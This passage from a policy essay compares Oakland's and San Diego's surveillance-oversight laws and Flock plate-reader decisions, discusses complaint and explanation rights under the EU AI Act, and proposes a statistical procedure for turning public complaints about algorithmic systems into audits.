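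### San Diego's weaker law

San Diego adopted a similar law in 2022. The city had bought streetlights to save energy and study traffic, and police had used their cameras without the public's knowledge (KPBS, 2024). The new law required an inventory of surveillance tools, reports on their effects, community meetings and review by a volunteer board. The San Diego City Council ordinance that established the board gives it only an advisory role, as in Oakland.

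The city then weakened the law twice. In 2023 it extended the deadline for approving existing tools from one year to four, according to the San Diego City Council's 2024 amendment. That amendment removed some tools from review. Courthouse News lists exemptions for security cameras at public facilities, a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also access, and city staff on federal task forces. Oakland's commission, by contrast, was still reviewing agreements with federal task forces in September 2026.

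Some narrowing was reasonable. Times of San Diego reports that the city had identified about 300 technologies, including internet search engines, and had reviewed only a few by 2024. Oakland's police had to submit at least one of their existing tools each month, and at that pace 300 reviews would take 25 years. Exempting search engines would have saved the board's time at little risk. Exempting a database that border officers can use is much harder to justify, since immigrants have an obvious reason to fear it.

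Even so, San Diego eventually went further than Oakland. On 16 November 2026 its council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to stop using Flock on 500 streetlight cameras. This account comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, which campaigned against the cameras. In it, council member Sean Elo-Rivera called young opponents' scepticism "a rational fear" that came from understanding the tools.

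Several council members had changed their minds around the time the city discovered that an officer may have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, also mention growing concern about privacy and police abuse. Many opponents feared who could search the data and for what. The suspected misuse is evidence about that concern, though not about how accurately the cameras read plates.

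The city with the weaker law ended its contract, while the one with the stronger law approved an expansion. Two cities are too few to show what such laws achieve on average, but formal review does not decide the outcome without political pressure. It helps by forcing police to put on record the facts that opponents need. Oakland's residents know how many plates the cameras recorded because the law requires an annual report.

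### Rights under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on organisations that use AI for listed "high-risk" purposes, such as deciding who gets public benefits. Article 27 requires some of them to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. This requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the possible harms, and what they will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. They must also send the results to a national regulator, but have no firm duty to consult the groups they identify.

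Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the regulator. The complainant does not have to be personally affected, so an advocacy group could act for people who are afraid to come forward. The regulator has to take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to an investigation or a decision on the merits.

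Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when they suffer a legal or similarly serious effect from a decision based on a high-risk system. The organisation using the system must explain what part it played and the main reasons for the decision. This would help someone contest the decision, but it would not reveal how the system treated other people.

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for these uses, including Article 27, to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover Articles 85 and 86, so people can already complain. The right to an explanation is less certain in practice, because it depends on a definition of "high-risk" that is among the postponed rules.

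The Act also has a gap that matters for several of the disputed systems, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. DUO's table of risk points would therefore probably fall outside the definition. Oakland's law avoids this problem by defining a tool by the information it collects or analyses, not by how it is programmed.

### How complaints travel in a Dutch city

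*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to complaints about one such rule-based tool. Caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use Avola, which turns welfare law into a set of rules, to help decide who is eligible for benefits. The city describes Avola and 17 other systems in use in its public algorithm register.

The researchers worked with four city employees, two staff from a municipal ombudsman, which mediates between residents and the city, and two from civil-society organisations. In workshops, six of the eight drew and corrected a map of everyone who controls Avola or receives information about it. The researchers then used a method from industrial safety, which treats an accident as a failure of control, to look for places where a warning fails to reach someone who could act on it.

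The researchers traced a complaint from a resident to the relevant department and then to the responsible caseworker. The city's assessment recorded that nobody tracked Avola's error rate, because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". They concluded that the city might be handling complaints one at a time and never analysing them together. If so, nobody would notice a recurring fault or ask the developer to fix it.

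They derived this possible failure from the map rather than observing it. They did not examine complaint files, and no benefit recipients took part. But the scenario is credible, because DUO kept its objections on paper and Amsterdam did not sort complaints about its welfare staff by subject. The lack of a measured error rate is also a poor reason to believe that errors are rare.

Participants added other routes for complaints, through the ombudsman, the data protection authority, the courts and the AI Act. More routes help individuals, but they can hide a repeated fault. If 40 people report the same fault, split evenly among five bodies, each body sees only eight cases. The register does not solve this. It records that the city carried out two risk assessments, but not what they found. De Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers more for ombudsmen, journalists and civil-society groups,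 who have the time and skill to use them.

### A procedure for acting on complaints

A better procedure would start by recording every complaint under the name of the system it concerns. All the bodies that receive complaints should use the same names, which could come from a register. They should also record the complainant's group if the complainant agrees.

An analyst would then compare the number of complaints from each group with the number of people affected in that group. Suppose a benefits model screens 20,000 people, of whom 4,000 belong to a minority. If 24 of 60 complaints come from the minority, its members complain at a rate of 6 per 1,000, compared with 2.25 per 1,000 for everyone else. If the rates were equal, the minority would file about 12 complaints, and chance alone would produce 24 or more only about once in 3,000 times. The difference is a good reason to check the model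 for bias, though it does not prove bias, because the minority may be more willing to complain.

The authority should decide in advance what level of distrust triggers an audit. It can base that level on how likely a failure must be to justify the cost of an audit, and on how many comparisons it makes. A regulator that checked 50 systems four times a year would make 200 comparisons. If it audited every result that had a one-in-20 probability of occurring by chance, it would order about ten needless audits a year. With a threshold of one in 1,000, it would order about one every five years, but it would miss more real problems, especially in small groups. Several independent reports of the same specific fault should therefore trigger an audit regardless of the totals. The authority should also audit some systems at random, because frightened people may not complain.

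The authority should then publish the result, even if it finds no fault. *City report on Flock cameras finds no sanctuary violation by SFPD* (Daly and Duryea, 2026) describes a review by the city of San Francisco of whether police had shared plate data in breach of its limits on helping immigration enforcement. The review found no violation by the police, but it was still useful because it recommended five changes, including deleting data after 30 days. *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) describes a review of Seattle's police surveillance centre, released by outside auditors, that recommended requiring warrants to search the centre's footage.

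The department that uses the system should reply to each finding by a fixed date and give reasons for anything it refuses to change. The rules should also name who can suspend the system, and this should not be the department that bought it. Without such a rule, even a strong recommendation may have no effect. *Flock cameras under scrutiny* (Mace, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Marin County's oversight commission unanimously recommended an immediate halt to the sheriff's plate readers. That recommendation does not oblige the sheriff to stop using them.

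Parts of this procedure already exist.

| Step | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Record complaints by system and group | Oakland police must summarise complaints about each tool | Sorting them by group |
| Compare them with the people affected | Oakland police must report the race of people subject to a tool, unless the commission waives this | Comparing those people with the complainants |
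| Set a level that triggers an audit | Nothing in Oakland's law or the AI Act | The whole step |
| Publish the result | San Francisco and Seattle reviews; Oakland's annual reports | A deadline for publishing every audit |
| Require a reasoned reply | Oakland's council must make findings on benefits, rights and alternatives | An answer to each objection |
| Name who can suspend use | Oakland's council can end use | A temporary halt during an audit |

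The comparison between groups is especially easy to lose. In June 2026 Oakland's commission recommended continuing a waiver of race reporting for the police crime laboratory. The law allows a waiver when collecting the data would be too burdensome or intrusive for what it would reveal. That concern is fair, because a distrustful community may not want police to hold more data about it. An independent statistics office could do the comparison and release only totals, as Statistics Netherlands did for DUO.

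### Flooding, representation and cover

An organised group could flood the complaint channel. If campaigners sent 500 copies of one letter about the benefits model, a simple count would be useless. Flooding can also hide a problem. In the example, the minority is 20% of the population but made 24 of the 60 complaints, or 40%. Adding 60 false complaints from people outside the minority would reduce its share to 20%, and the disparity would no longer show.

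An authority can limit both abuses by counting separate incidents and checking that each complainant has a case with the system. To protect people who fear reprisals, an ombudsman could check this and pass on the complaint without a name. The authority should not discard copies of a template letter, since people who cannot easily write their own may depend on it, but should count them together as support for one allegation. If a flood of complaints still set off the trigger, the damage would be limited as long as the trigger led only to an audit and not to automatic suspension.

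Representatives are a harder problem because nobody can verify whom they speak for. Oakland's commission has a seat for each of seven council districts, one at-large seat and one for the mayor. Two district seats were vacant in September 2025. Seats are not assigned by experience of policing, so few members may be people whom police often stop. In June 2026 only five members attended, the minimum for a meeting. Officials should therefore treat the commission's vote as informed advice rather than a measure of public opinion, and publish dissenting views alongside it.

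Officials can also use consultation as cover for a decision they have already made. Gordon (2026), who has spent almost two decades designing public meetings for local governments, writes in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that governments gain political power from holding a meeting but rarely act on what they collect. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the risk in Oakland. In June 2026 the commission unanimously passed seven motions about surveillance and data tools, and the draft minutes record no discussion of five of them. Members may have studied the reports beforehand, and routine tools may need little debate, but officials can now cite the commission's finding that civil rights are safe.

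One way to detect when public participation is being used as cover is to list each recommendation with the change it led to or the reason for rejecting it. If nothing has changed after several years, residents have good reason to stop taking part. Gordon also describes a more promising approach in Evanston, Illinois, where residents of a mostly Black neighbourhood examined figures on their life expectancy before the city published them. They could add local knowledge while it might still affect what the city did.

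### The case for a community veto

On the refusal view, none of these improvements is enough, because the authority can still hear every objection and go ahead anyway. Oakland's commission studied and rejected the Flock expansion, but was overruled by seven votes to one. Elections offer little protection if most voters are unlikely to suffer the harm. A minority that makes up 15% of the electorate can vote unanimously and still lose, and a government that has mistreated it may have done so with the majority's support.

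Better testing does not address this argument, because a camera that reads every plate correctly is more useful to immigration officers and can make the feared harm worse. A council also cannot fully reverse its decision later, since it cannot recall data that other agencies have already copied. People can avoid a street camera only by staying off the street, so they can refuse it only collectively. Supporters of a veto conclude that the people who would bear the harm should hold that veto.

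Defenders of elected authority reply that a council answers to all residents, including victims of crime, and that voters can remove its members, while an advisory commission is unelected. If Oakland's commission had a veto and could use it by simple majority, three members at a meeting of five could block a decision by the elected council. Giving the veto to "the affected community" instead would require someone to decide who belongs to it. Plate readers affect drivers, immigrants, people whom police often stop and people who live with gun violence, and many residents belong to several of these groups.

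Some of those residents want the system. The Oakland reporter had seen supporters complain online that the promised cameras never came, but thought most of the city probably opposed Flock by then. San Diego's earlier streetlight cameras helped police investigate a fatal shooting. They also recorded a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and the footage later helped convict the deputy. A veto on behalf of people who distrust the police could have deprived them of that evidence.

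These replies are strong arguments against a permanent veto, but they do not justify letting a council override specific objections without answering them. Letting the commission delay a tool would be a reasonable compromise. If the commission rejected a tool on specific grounds, the city could not use it until an independent auditor had examined those grounds and the council had replied in public. The delay would need a time limit so that it could not become a veto. Under this rule, Oakland's council could still have approved the Flock expansion, but only after finding out whether immigration officers could get the data.
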